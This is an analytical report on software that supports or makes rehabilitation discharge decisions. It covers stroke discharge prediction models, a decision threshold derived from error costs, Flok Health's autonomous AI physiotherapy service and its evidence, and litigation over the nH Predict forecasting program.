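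Research on where patients go after a stroke supports this wider view. *Risk prediction models for discharge disposition in patients with stroke* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of models that predict whether a patient will go home. Models in five of the studies use the cognitive part of the Functional Independence Measure, which rates how much help a person needs, and models in four use the motor part. Other predictors include living alone, falls risk, depression and household income. In Taiwan, *Combined Functional Assessment for Predicting Clinical Outcomes in Stroke Patients* linked better balance, cognition and performance in daily activities to fewer readmissions.

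Software can observe some of these things, mostly indirectly:

| What counts | What software could observe | What someone still has to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls risk | Unsteady walking; falls in the record | Falls she told nobody about; loose rugs and steep stairs |
| Cognition | Scores on a screen-based test | Whether she remembers to turn off the cooker |
| Medication | The prescription list | Whether she takes the right tablets at the right time |
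| Home | Only what staff enter | Whether the equipment has arrived and fits |
| Carers | A box marked "lives with husband" | Whether he is able and willing to help her at night |
| Her goals | Goals that the therapist typed in | Whether they still matter to her |
| Further gain | The trend in her scores | What a different kind of therapy might achieve |

Under England's *Hospital discharge and community support guidance*, the NHS and local authorities should involve unpaid carers and family in discharge decisions where appropriate. A program can remind staff to ask a patient's husband for his views, but it shouldn't infer them from his address.

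### A rule in seven steps

The steps below use NICE's criteria where they exist. The order of the steps is a suggestion that no trial has tested. Before applying them, the team has to specify whether discharge means leaving the unit or ending therapy, because these need different evidence.

1. Check the conditions that always block discharge. For leaving the unit, these include an unsafe home, missing equipment, nobody to give the help she needs with transfers or medicines, and unresolved doubt about her mental capacity. For either kind of discharge, they include a recent fall that no clinician has assessed and any red flag, meaning a sign of serious disease or danger that calls for urgent medical assessment. An unanswered question also blocks discharge.
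2. Check that the data are recent and complete enough to use. If they aren't, the software gives no probability.
3. Look for evidence that she can do what she needs to do at home. To end therapy, look for evidence that she has met her goals or reached a real plateau.
4. Compare the probability that she is not ready with a threshold that the service has set in advance.
5. Defer to a clinician if the case is close to the threshold or unlike the patients in the software's tests.
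6. Ask the patient. If she disagrees, a clinician discusses it with her before anything happens.
7. Give her a route back, with a named contact, a date for a follow-up call and no need for a new referral.

The blocking conditions come first because a favourable average can hide a single serious problem. In *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025) compared software with doctors in an American intensive care unit. They reviewed 307 disagreements and attributed 25 to data errors. In these cases the software rated patients ready for discharge while they were on dialysis, high-flow oxygen or drugs to support their blood pressure. Where a recent value was missing, the software could reuse one from as far back as admission. A separate check for dialysis would have prevented some of those errors, whatever probability the model gave.

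The third step needs a strict definition of a plateau. Failing to detect a gain is weak evidence of a plateau, as the earlier calculations on false plateaus showed, so the team should check whether the data rule out a gain that would matter. With a standard error of measurement of 3 FMA points and one test at each end, a measured change of zero is compatible with a true gain of up to about 8 points. With four independent tests at each end, the upper limit falls to about 4 points, which would rule out a gain of 5. Even then, the result shows a plateau only in what the FMA measures and only under the therapy she has had so far.

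Suppose the software proposes ending our patient's therapy at month 3 and gives a 7% probability that she is not ready. No blocking condition applies and the recordings are good. But she hasn't reached her goal of cooking for her grandchildren again, and her ARAT score has tripled since week 2. The rule stops at the third step and her therapy continues, so nobody needs to consider the 7% probability.

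### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the patient is not ready, *H* the loss from a premature discharge and *W* the loss from a needless delay. Both losses can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one. A correct decision has a loss of zero.

If the service discharges her, the expected cost is *pH*. If it keeps her, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*, because keeping her is a mistake only if she was ready. Discharge is the better choice when

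*pH* < (1 − *p*)*W*

which rearranges to

*p* < *W* / (*W* + *H*)

If a premature discharge (*H*) is nine times as bad as a needless delay (*W*), the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If an easy return to rehabilitation lowers *H* to four times *W*, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

The formula is standard in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer derived it in 1975, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same form to allocate donor kidneys. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* uses it in reverse, to infer from a person's risk threshold how bad they consider one error relative to the other. For example, a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were at least 20%, but not if it were lower, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

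*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that the cut-offs used in practice are generally not based on the 1975 result, and calls the usual 50% a convention. For discharge, a 50% cut-off would imply that sending a patient home too early is no worse than keeping her too long. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues against choosing the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because the two kinds of error are almost never equally important in medicine.

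The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose *H* is nine times *W*, and patients whom the software rates at 10% are really unready 20% of the time. Discharging one of them then has an expected loss of 1.8*W*, compared with 0.8*W* for keeping her. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, found that most of the models it tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A service can partly compensate by trying several cut-offs on cases clinicians have already reviewed. For each cut-off, it adds up *H* for every premature discharge and *W* for every needless delay, then chooses the cut-off with the lowest total. This requires the software to rank patients correctly by risk, and the service has to repeat the test when its patients or the software change.

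The threshold for discharge changes if the software can defer to a clinician. Suppose the burden of a clinician's review is half that of a needless delay, and the review always gives the right answer. With *H* at nine times *W*, discharging the patient without review is best only when 9*p* is below 0.5, which means *p* is below 5.6%. Keeping the patient without review is best when *p* is above 50%. A clinician should review patients in between. The 10% threshold is therefore too lax for a service that can offer such reviews. Reviewers do make mistakes, which narrows the range of *p* in which review is worthwhile.

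### Who should set the costs

The threshold affects people differently. The patient bears most of *H*, while much of *W* falls on people waiting for a bed or a therapist. A payer saves money on early discharges and may not pay for what follows. The vendor bears little of *H* or *W*, so its default setting shouldn't determine the threshold.

NICE's *Rationale and impact* describes the conflict between patients' needs and therapists' limited time. Services sometimes stop rehabilitation after a set period even when patients feel they need more, and some patients feel abandoned. The committee decided that rehabilitation should continue as long as it helps patients meet their goals. This rules out a fixed time limit but doesn't specify what risk of error is acceptable when discharging patients.

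Clinicians, former patients and carers could reasonably set a default threshold for the service and publish it. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest treating the threshold as a preference. A panel can state its preference without discussing probabilities, by saying how many people it would keep needlessly to spare one person a premature discharge. An answer of nine gives a threshold of 10%, and 19 gives 5%.

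One default won't suit everyone. A fall has worse consequences for someone who lives alone and can't get up off the floor, so the risk of falling accepted at her discharge should be lower. Patients should also be able to ask for more caution, but they can't have unlimited therapy while others wait.

Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% is justified only if patients can get back into care when they need it. A phone number is little help to a patient with aphasia who can't explain what is wrong, or to one who doesn't notice that she is getting worse, so staff have to call these patients. Returning to care can restore therapy that stopped too soon, but it can't undo a broken hip. The option to return therefore justifies a higher threshold for ending therapy more readily than for leaving the unit.

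### A thousand discharge decisions

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 patients are not ready for discharge, and the software detects unreadiness with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. It discharges everyone it classifies as ready.

| | Software discharges | Software keeps | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| Not ready | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 775 | 225 | 1,000 |

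Ten patients go home too early and 135 stay needlessly. The premature discharges are 1.3% of all discharges, well below 10%, because the threshold limits each patient's risk and most patients' risk is far below that limit. If 300 of the 1,000 patients were not ready, the same software would discharge 30 of them, and they would make up 4.8% of all discharges.

With *H* at nine times *W*, the errors cost 10 × 9 + 135 = 225 units. Discharging everyone would cost 900, and so would keeping everyone. The software is clearly useful on these assumptions, but a different cut-off might be better. Suppose a more lenient one has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so that 20 patients leave prematurely and 45 stay needlessly:

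| Cost of premature discharge | Stricter cut-off (10 premature, 135 needless) | Lenient cut-off (20 premature, 45 needless) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times a needless delay | 175 | 125 |
| 9 times | 225 | 225 |
| 19 times | 325 | 425 |

The lenient cut-off adds 10 premature discharges and avoids 90 delays, so the two cut-offs are equally good if one premature discharge does as much harm as nine delays. A vendor that reports only accuracy would favour the lenient cut-off because it makes 65 errors instead of 145.

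If clinicians reviewed only the 225 patients the software keeps, they would shorten some of the needless delays. They would not catch any of the ten premature discharges, because those patients are among the 775 the software discharges without review.

### What current models can predict

*External Validation of a Machine Learning Model* (van der Gun, Selles and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of a model for arm recovery. The model predicts a patient's ARAT score six months after a stroke. Its developers built it on Dutch patients with a first ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blockage), then tested it on 80 patients from a Danish rehabilitation hospital, including some with a bleed or an earlier stroke. The median error was 5.7 points in the Danish patients and 3.9 in 58 Dutch patients whom the developers had kept out of training. The difference could be due to chance.

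Calibration was good for predicted scores of 40 or more and poor for low ones. The fitted line had a slope of 0.66 and an intercept of 18.3, where perfect calibration would give 1 and 0. Patients with a predicted score of 10 would therefore score about 25 on average. That average is misleading, because patients with low predictions tended to end either below 10 or above 35. For one patient who scored 0 on day 11, the model predicted a poor outcome with high confidence, but the patient recovered far better than predicted. Van der Gun and colleagues warn against using low predictions to justify less rehabilitation, so a discharge rule shouldn't use them that way.

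Another problem with using any such forecast to end therapy is that it doesn't estimate how much worse a patient would do without therapy, which the therapist needs to know to decide whether to stop. All the Danish patients received standard rehabilitation, so the model predicts only how well someone will do with it.

The evidence is weaker for models that predict discharge destination. Xu and colleagues rated all 14 studies at high risk of bias, and only four included external validation. The five validated models they could combine had an average area under the curve of 0.80, but results varied widely between studies. The highest figure in the review, 0.95, came from a model that nobody had tested at another site. The area under the curve for a Swiss model by Veerbeek and colleagues fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on external validation. Nine studies addressed calibration, mostly with a significance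 test that doesn't show how far off the predicted probabilities are or in which direction.

A model can also be well calibrated and still miss the patients who matter most. *Prediction Model for Discharge Destination in Older Patients After Hip Fracture Surgery* reports reasonable calibration, but the model identified only 9.6% of the patients who went to a nursing home. It seldom predicted that outcome because few patients had it. A ward that took "not a nursing home" to mean "safe at home" would miss the rest of these patients.

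*Prediction of Discharge Functional Independence Measure Scores From Routine Admission Variables* predicted function at discharge from age, time since the stroke and two admission scores. The calibration slopes were close to 1, but the data came from one hospital, and a regression usually looks well calibrated where its developers fitted it. *Time-updated Prediction of Discharge Functional Independence in Patients with Stroke* found that adding a three-week reassessment to admission data improved predictions for severely affected patients. That is a good reason to update forecasts during the stay, though this study also used one hospital and had only internal validation. A national study, *Prediction of Long-Term Functional Outcome Following Different Rehabilitation Pathways*, tested its models on separate data but lacked data on patients' function when they left the stroke unit and on whether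 they received the planned rehabilitation.

Length of stay is easy to record but hard to interpret. Bijl, Mudzi and Comley-White (2023) reviewed 243 South African patient files in *Predictors of patient length of stay post stroke rehabilitation*. Stays ranged from 3 to 112 days, and motor function at admission was the strongest predictor of length of stay. A model could learn to predict those stays accurately even if no one knew which were the right length.

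### Why a model learns past practice

Developers often train a discharge model to match the dates when past patients left, whether staff chose those dates because the patients were ready or because someone else needed the bed.

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, used records from four Oxfordshire hospitals to predict who would leave within 24 hours. The area under the curve was 0.86 for emergency admissions. The most informative kinds of data included medication, antibiotics and measures of hospital crowding. The model also counted deaths and transfers as discharges. That makes sense for forecasting free beds, which was one of the study's aims, but a therapist can't use such a model to judge who is ready to go home.

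Some models detect decisions that staff have already made. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier American model whose area under the curve rose from 0.86 to 0.92 when it also used data on how often staff updated, viewed or printed patients' notes. Staff probably handle the notes more when they are preparing a discharge, so the extra accuracy would be weak evidence that the discharge was wise.

Bed pressure also affects stroke care before discharge. *Stressed systems* (Blauenfeldt, Damgaard and Simonsen, 2023) found that patients in Denmark were less likely to reach the stroke unit within three hours of their first symptoms when at least 85% of stroke beds were full. A model trained on such records would learn from the care patients got on crowded days, with no information about the care they should have got.

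The error can grow with each version of the model. Suppose patients are ready on day 20, but half of them leave four days early because the ward is full. The average recorded stay is 18 days, so the model predicts day 18. Staff start to treat day 18 as the right date, and on busy days they still send people home four days before it. The next version, trained on stays of 18 and 14 days, predicts day 16. Each version would look accurate when tested against the latest records.

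Removing bed occupancy from the inputs doesn't solve this, because the early dates remain in the training data. Developers can instead define readiness by what happened after discharge. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) used a model whose developers labelled intensive care patients as ready if they later left hospital alive without returning to intensive care. To get enough examples of patients who were not ready, the developers added data from earlier in those patients' stays, when they were clearly too ill to leave. Telling a very sick patient from a recovering one is easier than judging a patient on the day the team is considering discharge, so accuracy on such data may overstate how well the model would perform on real discharge decisions.

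Survival without readmission is also too low a standard for rehabilitation. A patient can stay out of hospital for a year and never regain the use of her hand because her therapy stopped too soon. A service has to measure patients' function again after discharge to learn from such cases.

### Comparisons with clinicians

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned patients to discharge by software or by clinicians, in rehabilitation or elsewhere, although a trial registry may list one. The closest studies compare decisions in intensive care, where a discharged patient usually moves to a ward with nurses.

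Wu and colleagues report that software and doctors agreed on 84.5% of patient-days. Most of those were days when both would have kept the patient, and kappa, calculated from their counts, is only about 0.28. The software agreed with 89 of the doctors' 209 discharges. Patients discharged against the software's prediction were about twice as likely to die or return to intensive care within 72 hours as those it classified as ready, though the paper's discussion section reports a sevenfold difference. The software may therefore have detected risks that doctors missed. Wu and colleagues describe its Brier score of 0.254 as good calibration, but this score is the average squared error of the probabilities, and predicting 50% every time would score slightly better, at 0.25.

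*Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* collected its data prospectively, but it too measured agreement with clinicians, whose own discharge decisions vary. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* includes an American study in which readmissions fell after a hospital introduced software to support its clinicians. The study used similar hospitals for comparison. Its results suggest that software can help people plan discharges, but it didn't test software that makes the decision.

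A trial of software-led discharge would have to be large. If clinicians discharged 1.3% of patients prematurely and the software 2.6%, the trial would need about 1,800 discharged patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wu and colleagues compared the software with doctors on only 509 admissions.

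## Software that discharges patients without a clinician

The NHS began using software that discharges patients before any trial of that size had been done. Flok Health, a Cambridge company founded in 2022, treats back pain through a phone app that can assess a patient, treat them for several weeks and discharge them without a clinician. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers in England, has registered Flok as a provider, so the company treats patients on a trust's behalf instead of licensing software to the trust's own physiotherapists. Flok doesn't treat stroke, but its app is the clearest example so far of software that makes the discharge decision.

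### From referral to discharge

The fullest public description is Edinburgh BioQuarter's *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times*, most of which also appears word for word on NHS Lothian's website. The wording seems to be Flok's own. Patients refer themselves or are referred by a GP or community clinic, and have a video assessment on their phones the same day. The software replies to their answers by assembling recorded footage of a real physiotherapist.

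After the assessment, the software accepts the patient for treatment, redirects her to another service such as her GP or the NHS 111 helpline, or passes her to one of Flok's clinicians for a remote appointment. According to Digital Health's *AI physiotherapist approved to make autonomous decisions* (2025), the clinicians assess people with more complex symptoms and either approve them for digital treatment or send them elsewhere.

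An accepted patient has a weekly video appointment, in which the software asks about her symptoms, prescribes exercises and pain management, and adjusts the programme. Most patients in the first pilots started with six appointments and could then use as many sessions as they liked for several months.

Edinburgh BioQuarter says the software can discharge a patient, or advise her on what to do next, once she finishes the course or her condition improves. Improvement is evidence that she may be ready for discharge, but she could finish the six weekly sessions without improving. The description doesn't specify how much improvement is enough. The months of open access let her come back if her pain returns, but they help less if exercise won't treat the cause.

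Flok calls the program that makes these decisions a clinical decision engine, and wrote it in its own programming language. The company says the engine has built-in guard rails and records each decision, with its reasons, in the patient's health record. Digital Watch's *AI physiotherapy service helps UK patients manage back pain* contrasts the engine with generative AI and describes a set of questions with over a billion possible combinations. These descriptions suggest that the engine follows rules written by people, unlike xAARA, which uses trained models. An invented example of such a rule is "If the patient reports new numbness between her legs and trouble passing urine, stop and send her to urgent care."

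Rules have advantages for discharge because the same answers always produce the same decision, and an auditor can trace a wrong decision to the rule that caused it. But DigitalHealth.London's *Flok Health*, a profile by a programme that supports health technology companies, mentions "training" the system for other conditions, so a buyer should ask whether any part of it learns from data.

### From triage to diagnosis

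*First NHS physiotherapy clinic run by AI to start this year* (Marsh, 2024) described the system as providing "autonomous assessment and triage as opposed to diagnosis". The system was then a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, in which most manufacturers declare their own compliance with the rules. In October 2025, Digital Health reported that the system had moved to Class IIa under EU regulations, which requires assessment by an outside body, and that it could now make diagnostic decisions without supervision.

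The software was apparently discharging patients long before the new certificate. Around June 2024, Edinburgh BioQuarter described Flok as managing care from self-referral to discharge, with more than 98% of patients on a fully automated pathway. The large pilot in Cambridgeshire also ended before the certificate. There was never much difference between triage and diagnosis, because a program that clears a patient for exercises in effect rules out a dangerous cause of the pain.

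NICE's *Digital technologies for managing non-specific low back pain* (2024) lists Flok, an AI physiotherapist, among five technologies that "can only be used in research", and says access should be through company, research or non-core NHS funding. NICE last reviewed the guidance in April 2026 and left Flok's status unchanged. The Next Web's *Flok Health raises $12.5M to scale an AI physiotherapist* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the NHS has signed off on the software working alone.

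By then the service was available in 11 NHS areas, according to Digital Health's *AI physiotherapy clinic expands across 11 NHS regions* (2026). In October 2025 NHS England had told trusts to consider where they could quickly deploy digital services with suitable regulatory approval. A trust that follows this advice may use Flok more widely than NICE recommends. Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust's *Flok Health AI MSK Clinic* (2025), the notice of a £100,000 contract, describes a service that will "fully manage eligible patients" and doesn't mention a study. It also doesn't give the source of the money, so the contract may still meet NICE's funding condition.

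The contract covers low back pain and sciatica (pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve). Flok plans to add other conditions, but Digital Health reported that these need further regulatory clearances. In June 2026 The Next Web wrote that services for hip pain, knee pain and women's pelvic health were due to launch that year. Flok seems not to have announced any of these launches by early October. A buyer should assume that the software is only for low back pain and sciatica until Flok can show a clearance that names another condition.

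### What the pilots reported

| Reported result | Setting | Who supplied the figure | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1,000 people referred themselves | Four NHS organisations, May to December 2023 | Flok | All were NHS staff |
| 92% cleared at once, 5% redirected, 3% assessed by a clinician | NHS Lothian, 2023 | Flok and NHS Lothian | Number of patients not given |
| Back-pain waiting list down 55% | Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, 2025 | Flok | No comparison area |
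| 856 clinician hours saved a month | Same pilot | Flok | Method not given |
| Waits for all muscle and joint conditions down 44% | Same pilot | The trust | Other measures ran at the same time |
| 2.4 million people | 11 NHS areas, February 2026 | Digital Health's report | People with access, not people treated |

The 2025 pilot ran for 12 weeks between February and June. The Guardian's *First NHS AI-run physio clinic in England halves back-pain waiting list* (2025) attributes the 55% and the 856 hours to the company. It reports the trust's 44% as the combined effect of Flok and measures such as community assessment days. The Guardian says more than 2,500 patients could access the service during the pilot, while McMillan (2025), in *Flok Health's AI technology breaks the mould*, says Flok treated more than 2,500 referrals.

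A saving of 856 hours a month is at least plausible. Over 12 weeks it would come to about 2,360 hours, or a little under an hour for each of 2,500 patients. Clinicians told NICE's external assessors that someone referred for physiotherapy has four sessions on average, so the saving could easily be larger if most of these patients would otherwise have seen a physiotherapist. But hours saved during a pilot don't account for appointments that patients need later because the treatment failed.

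The waiting list has a similar weakness as evidence. Under the November 2025 contract, Flok accepts patients directly from the trust's existing list, so moving a hundred people to the app shortens the list by a hundred that day, whether or not any of them gets better. Patients who want to start treatment benefit, but the shorter list is no evidence that the software discharges them at the right time. Neither The Guardian nor McMillan reports how many patients later went back to the trust's physiotherapists, a much more relevant figure.

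Patients' opinions became less favourable as the service grew. In the 2023 pilots, every surveyed patient rated Flok at least as good as a human physiotherapist, and 86% of participants reported improvement. In Cambridgeshire, 80% rated it at least as good as face-to-face care. DigitalHealth.London reports that 77% gave it that rating and over 75% reported improvement. The later figures are still good, but the pilot patients were NHS employees who had chosen to try an app, and their answers were a poor guide to other patients' opinions.

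Flok also reports an average gain of 6.16 points on the Musculoskeletal Health Questionnaire (MSK-HQ), on which patients rate their pain and function out of 56. According to Digital Health, a gain above 5 is clinically significant. NICE prefers this measure for back-pain technologies.

The average doesn't show how many patients gained 5 points. If the gains followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 points (an assumed figure), about 45% of patients would have gained less than 5, and about a quarter would have stayed the same or got worse. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the treatment. People tend to seek help when their pain is at its worst, and many would improve over the next six weeks without treatment. Measuring the treatment's effect requires a comparison group.

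### No known missed red flags

Edinburgh BioQuarter reports that Flok knows of no red flags missed in the trials. Flok followed up the patients whom its software directed to another service, partly to check that the triage was safe.

Following up the patients the software redirects can't reveal a missed red flag. Suppose 1,000 people use the service, ten of them have a serious illness, and the software redirects 50 people (all assumed figures). Good triage might redirect nine of the ten, and terrible triage only two. Following up the 50 can show how many were false alarms, but the missed cases, one or eight of them, would be among the other 950 people, most of whom the software had cleared for exercises.

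In Lothian, 92% of patients were cleared at once. The software asked about their symptoms every week, so it could have detected an illness that got worse during treatment. After discharge, though, Flok would learn of a missed illness only if someone reported it. A patient who goes to an emergency department with a compressed spinal nerve may not mention the app, and the hospital has no obvious reason to contact Flok. Even if a complete follow-up of about a thousand patients found no missed cases, it would be weak evidence of safety, because serious causes of back pain are rare.

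Of the 3% who saw a clinician, all but one were cleared for treatment by the software, and the remaining patient was sent to urgent care. The rule for doubtful cases therefore sent at least one person who needed urgent attention to a clinician. To test the software's other decisions, Flok could have asked the same clinicians to assess a random sample of the 92%, without telling them what the software had decided.

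Flok has published much less about the decision to discharge a patient than about the decision to accept one. The pilot reports give no figures for patients whose pain returned after discharge, who sought treatment elsewhere, or who stopped opening the app and so never answered the final questions.

### Several thousand synthetic patients a night

Flok also argues that its software is safe because the company creates several thousand synthetic patients every night and runs them through the clinic to check that the software behaves as expected. Programmers call this a regression test when it looks for things that have stopped working.

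Suppose a synthetic 35-year-old patient has back pain, numbness between the legs and new trouble passing urine. The software should refer this patient urgently. During the day, a programmer shortens the questionnaire and accidentally makes the bladder question appear only for patients over 50. That night, the test fails because the software clears the patient for exercises, and staff can correct the mistake in the morning. Testing with synthetic patients is a very good way to catch such errors, and an ordinary physiotherapy department has nothing like it.

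The tests don't need to cover every combination of answers, because many combinations depend on the same few rules. A well-chosen set can exercise every rule in one night, whereas trying a billion combinations once each would take about 900 years at an assumed 3,000 patients a night. An auditor should ask what share of the rules the tests cover, and particularly whether they cover every rule that leads to discharge.

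Tests on synthetic patients can't catch an illness that the designers left out. If nobody wrote a rule for an infected spinal disc, probably nobody created a synthetic patient who has one either. The designers also choose the synthetic patients' answers, and they may not anticipate that a real patient with bladder trouble could answer "no" when asked about it, because she has had it for years or because her son is in the room.

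The expected results can also become outdated. *NICE Drops Psychological Therapy From Its Low Back Pain Guideline*, a blog post by the exercise software company Physitrack, reports that on 29 July 2026 NICE withdrew two recommendations on psychological treatment. NHS Education for Scotland's *NHS Lothian Trial AI Digital Back Pain Clinic* (2026) lists mindfulness-based cognitive therapy as part of Flok's treatment. The withdrawal doesn't show that this therapy is harmful, and Flok may have reviewed its programme since. But the software would have passed its tests with synthetic patients both before and after the withdrawal, because they check whether it follows its rules, not whether those rules are still right.

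Flok's comparison of the nightly run to a large clinical audit is misleading, because a clinical audit examines the care of real patients and can find that one was harmed.

### The missing evaluation

*Digital technologies for managing low back pain (addendum)* (Davies, Malcolm and colleagues, 2023) assessed Flok and five other products for NICE. The assessors searched the main medical databases in November 2023 and examined the companies' submissions, but found no clinical evidence for Flok, whose first pilots were still running. They raised no concerns about the safety features of any of the six products, though they were judging how the products were designed to work. They wrote that Flok would need more evidence than most of the others because it replaces assessment and triage as well as treatment. The evidence would have to show that each stage works, including how accurate Flok's triage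 is compared with standard care.

Nearly three years later, no peer-reviewed study of Flok's outcomes seems to have appeared. NHS Education for Scotland published a one-paragraph summary of the Lothian pilot in March 2026, but it contains no results. The full evaluation would be worth requesting from NHS Lothian, because a trust considering the service needs to know how many patients Lothian followed, for how long, and whether it had a comparison group.

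A controlled trial of a new physiotherapy service is feasible in the NHS. In the PhysioDirect service, physiotherapists assessed and advised patients by telephone with help from computerised algorithms. According to the trial protocol, *'PhysioDirect' telephone assessment and advice services for physiotherapy*, researchers planned to randomly assign patients to PhysioDirect or usual care and measure outcomes at six weeks and six months. *Does a modified STarT Back Tool predict outcome* reports that 2,249 patients took part and that six-month results were available for 1,887 (84%). Flok's pilot in Cambridgeshire covered more patients in 12 weeks than took part in this trial. A similar trial of Flok could measure relapse after discharge, but would probably still be too small to compare rates of missed serious illness.

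### The physiotherapists' objection

Euan McComiskie of the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy, the profession's UK body, told Marsh that AI cannot yet replicate a physiotherapist's clinical judgement, and that patients' problems are becoming more complex and need individual treatment. Finn Stevenson, Flok's co-founder, said in the same article that the software adapts care to each patient's feedback, symptoms and progress, and that its triage undergoes "rigorous continuous testing".

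I think the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Flok doesn't claim to treat complex cases, so the question is whether its software recognises them. Stevenson's reply would settle that if the testing included patients whom the software cleared and a clinician also assessed, but the testing that Flok describes publicly uses synthetic patients.

A year later, the society's chief executive, John Cowman, made a different argument in The Guardian. He was concerned that patients who can't or don't want to use an app would lose out, and said recruitment freezes were keeping newly qualified physiotherapists out of NHS jobs. Stevenson has called autonomous care "the only viable way" to meet demand at scale. That is too strong if qualified physiotherapists are looking for work, since the NHS could also hire them, though software may still be cheaper. Patients who prefer a human could benefit from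 shorter queues, provided the trust keeps the hours it saves in the physiotherapy service and doesn't cut posts.

### Comparable services

No other physiotherapy service in the NHS seems to discharge patients by software alone. Flok claims to be the first in Europe to have clearance for fully autonomous care. A company's claim to be first is weak evidence, but the descriptions that Davies and colleagues compiled in 2023 support it:

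| Product | Who assesses the patient or manages treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Digital Therapist (Sword Health) | A physiotherapist carries out the first assessment with AI support |
| Joint Academy | Physiotherapists guide treatment and can discharge or refer patients |
| Phio Engage | Clinicians prescribe the exercises and answer messages |
| SelfBack | NHS staff assess patients before they start |

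These products may have changed since, so a buyer would need to check the current arrangements. The closest comparison for Flok's triage is DART, a digital tool that directs people with muscle and joint problems to a suitable service but doesn't treat or discharge them. *Evaluation of a Musculoskeletal Digital Assessment Routing Tool (DART)* describes a randomised crossover pilot in which each patient uses the tool and also sees a physiotherapist. The researchers deliberately chose a physiotherapist with more advanced skills than most of those who do triage. Flok could use the same design to test its triage.

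### Why the results do not carry over to stroke

Flok's software depends on what patients report, and most people with back pain can describe how much it hurts and what they can't do. Stroke patients with aphasia or neglect may not be able to do this reliably. Even our patient, who has neither problem, might truthfully say that she can lift a pan, not realising that she leans to do it. The public accounts of Flok don't describe any scoring of movement that could detect the leaning.

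A mistaken discharge also does more lasting harm in stroke rehabilitation than in back-pain treatment. Someone who leaves back-pain treatment too early will often only have a few more painful weeks and return to the app. A stroke patient who stops after a six-week course may miss therapy in the early period when patients improve most, so the acceptable risk of discharging her by mistake should be lower.

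The proportion of patients suitable for automation would also be much smaller for stroke. Flok could clear 92% of the Lothian patients at once because they were working adults, most of whom had ordinary back pain. A person has to check several of the conditions that block discharge from a stroke unit, so software could reach a similar figure only by omitting most of those checks.

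## Predicted discharge dates used to end payment for rehabilitation

Patients and their families in the United States are suing the insurers UnitedHealth and Humana over the forecasting program nH Predict. The plaintiffs say the program determined when payment for rehabilitation stopped. UnitedHealth says doctors made those decisions. By early October 2026, no court had ruled on who is right.

The patients had Medicare Advantage, federal health insurance for older people that is run by private companies. The dispute with UnitedHealth is mainly about skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or therapy after a hospital stay.

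### From six million records to a date

nH Predict compares a new patient with earlier ones. According to the patients' claims against Humana, summarised in the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), it matches them on diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. Thubron, in *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*, puts the database at six million patients, citing an investigation by the health news site STAT.

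If our patient were in an American nursing facility, the program might look for women about her age who had a stroke, lived with a husband and needed similar help to move. If they stayed 20 days on average, it might forecast a discharge on day 20. The exact formula is not public. The patients suing UnitedHealth claim the program does not account for other illnesses and infections caught during the stay. If they are right, our patient's forecast would still be day 20 after a week in bed with pneumonia.

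According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the program estimates the patient's length of stay, how much function she will gain, how much therapy and help at home she will need, her risk of returning to hospital, and where similar patients went next. Those estimates are useful for planning, since a family that knows the likely discharge date can order a commode or arrange home care in time.

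### How a forecast can influence payment without deciding it

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which it renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, manages these stays. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists or similar professionals, review patients already in a facility. They can extend coverage but can't end it. If they doubt that a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians called Medical Directors. UnitedHealth says the physicians assess each patient individually and don't rely on nH Predict.

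However, the company also says that coordinators use the program to help set the dates of these reviews, so the forecast has some influence even if every physician ignores it. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage. By day 22, a patient reviewed on days 14, 18 and 22 has a 14% chance of wrongly losing coverage, compared with 5% for a patient first reviewed on day 22. Two patients with the same needs could face different risks because the program gave them different dates.

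The insurer could measure this influence by hiding the forecast from coordinators for a random half of patients and comparing how long coverage lasted in the two groups. UnitedHealth's memorandum describes no such test.

### What the patients allege and what UnitedHealth admits

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

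UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, admits that the patient's records show the fractures, that he had physiotherapy in early July 2022 and that the plan did not cover his care after the denial. It denies the central claims about nH Predict.

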